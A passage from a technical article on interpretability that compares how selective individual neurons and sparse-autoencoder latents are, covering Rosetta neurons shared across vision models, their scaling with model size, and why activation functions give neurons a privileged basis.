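In the language model Gemma-2-2B, the average distance for 14 categories of encyclopedia text was 0.405 for neurons, 0.621 for the latents of an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, and 0.680 for those of one with about 65,000. The order was the same on the other four datasets. However, Fereidouni and colleagues set the distance to 1 for any neuron or latent that is active for only one concept. A and C would both score 1, and so would a latent that is active on a single input. This rule favours rarely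 active latents, and only about 93 of the 65,000 latents are active at a time. At that rate, the average distance could not exceed 0.1 if the distributions included inputs with zero activation. The high scores therefore probably describe only the inputs on which a latent is active, or depend heavily on the rule for single-concept activity.

### Neurons that recur across models

These comparisons average over many neurons, which hides large differences among individual neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* separates neurons that have a counterpart in another model, called Rosetta neurons, from those that don't.

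To find matching neurons, they run the same images through two independently trained models, align the positions in the images, and correlate every neuron of one model with every neuron of the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's closest counterpart. In each vision pair, one model generates images and the other, such as OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) or DINOv2, analyses them. The test images are 50,000 generated pictures spread evenly over the ImageNet classes. Models with random weights produced very few matches, so the matches depend on training.

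Larger models had more Rosetta neurons, but these made up a smaller share of all neurons. Their number grew roughly as

R = c · N^α,

where N is the total number of neurons and α was between 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, going from 40,000 to 600,000 neurons multiplies the number of Rosetta neurons by about 5, while their share falls to a third.

In OpenCLIP models, the share of monosemantic neurons rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the rest. At each model size, GPT-5.4 judged five sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five matched sets of other neurons, using the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly.

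The study explains this split with a model of limited capacity. Features differ in how much they help to reduce the network's loss, and the feature of rank r has an importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. The network divides a budget proportional to N among the features, and each feature's share determines how cleanly a single neuron represents it. Cleaning up an already clean feature brings less and less benefit. The best allocation gives the feature of rank r a cleanness of

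s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to rank r₀, and 0 beyond it,

where r₀ grows roughly as N^(1/β). Suppose that β = 2 and r₀ = 100. The feature of rank 10 has a cleanness of 99 and the feature of rank 50 has 3. In a network with four times as many neurons, r₀ is about 200, and the two values rise to 399 and 15. More features now have a clean neuron, and those that already had one become cleaner. But the network also represents many additional features beyond rank 200, which share the remaining neurons.

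The model accounts for both trends, though it assumes that networks represent more features than they have neurons. The evidence on selectivity is weaker than the evidence on numbers, because 20 top images don't show what a neuron does at moderate activations. The study presents the judgments as relative trends, not as a count of monosemantic neurons. These models also aren't ordinary classifiers, and the study didn't compute class-conditional distributions. If the pattern also holds for classifiers, a neuron picked at random from a larger network will more often be a poor choice for single-neuron analysis, but the best neurons will be better choices.

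### The case for neurons

Neurons have a special status in layers with an activation function because the function acts on each of them separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). The ReLU turns them into (1, 0). The same inputs are (0, −√2) when measured along axes rotated by 45 degrees, and a ReLU along those axes would give (0, 0). The choice of axes therefore changes what the network computes, whereas in a purely linear layer one could rotate the axes and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without affecting the network's output.

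A ReLU can remove a weak, unwanted response from a neuron by setting it to zero, but it can't do the same for an arbitrary weighted sum of neurons. This can encourage training to line up features with individual neurons, which is probably why rotating AlexNet's conv5 reduced the number of concepts. The comparison in CLIP used the residual stream between the transformer's blocks and the output of its final projection. No activation function acts on the individual neurons in those places, so there is less reason to expect them to be selective. The Rosetta study instead used neurons inside the blocks, immediately after the activation function.

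Measuring neurons doesn't require training or trusting another model. Two people who run the same images through the same AlexNet get the same distributions for neuron fc6.1199. With an autoencoder, the result also depends on the number of latents and the penalty on active ones. In the CLIP study, the best latent's score in layer 11 of the same network ranged from 0.61 to 1.00 depending on the type and size of the autoencoder. Colin and colleagues chose matrix factorisation partly because autoencoders are sensitive to such settings, and partly because autoencoders can learn directions with negative weights, which may point to activations that a layer can't produce after a ReLU.

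A neuron's activation is exactly what the next layer receives, whereas an autoencoder describes its own reconstruction of the layer. Anything the reconstruction leaves out has no latent, and in the experiments with *DUNE* described earlier, putting autoencoders into the network usually lowered its accuracy.

Measuring single neurons is not enough, because a layer can contain selectivity that no single neuron shows. The bus and butterfly example shows this, and Leavitt and Morcos still found selective weighted sums of neurons in late layers after penalising selective neurons. But single neurons are an easy place to start, and a direction that no neuron in one layer represents is sometimes computed by a neuron in the next, like the one that applies a ReLU to a₁ − a₂.
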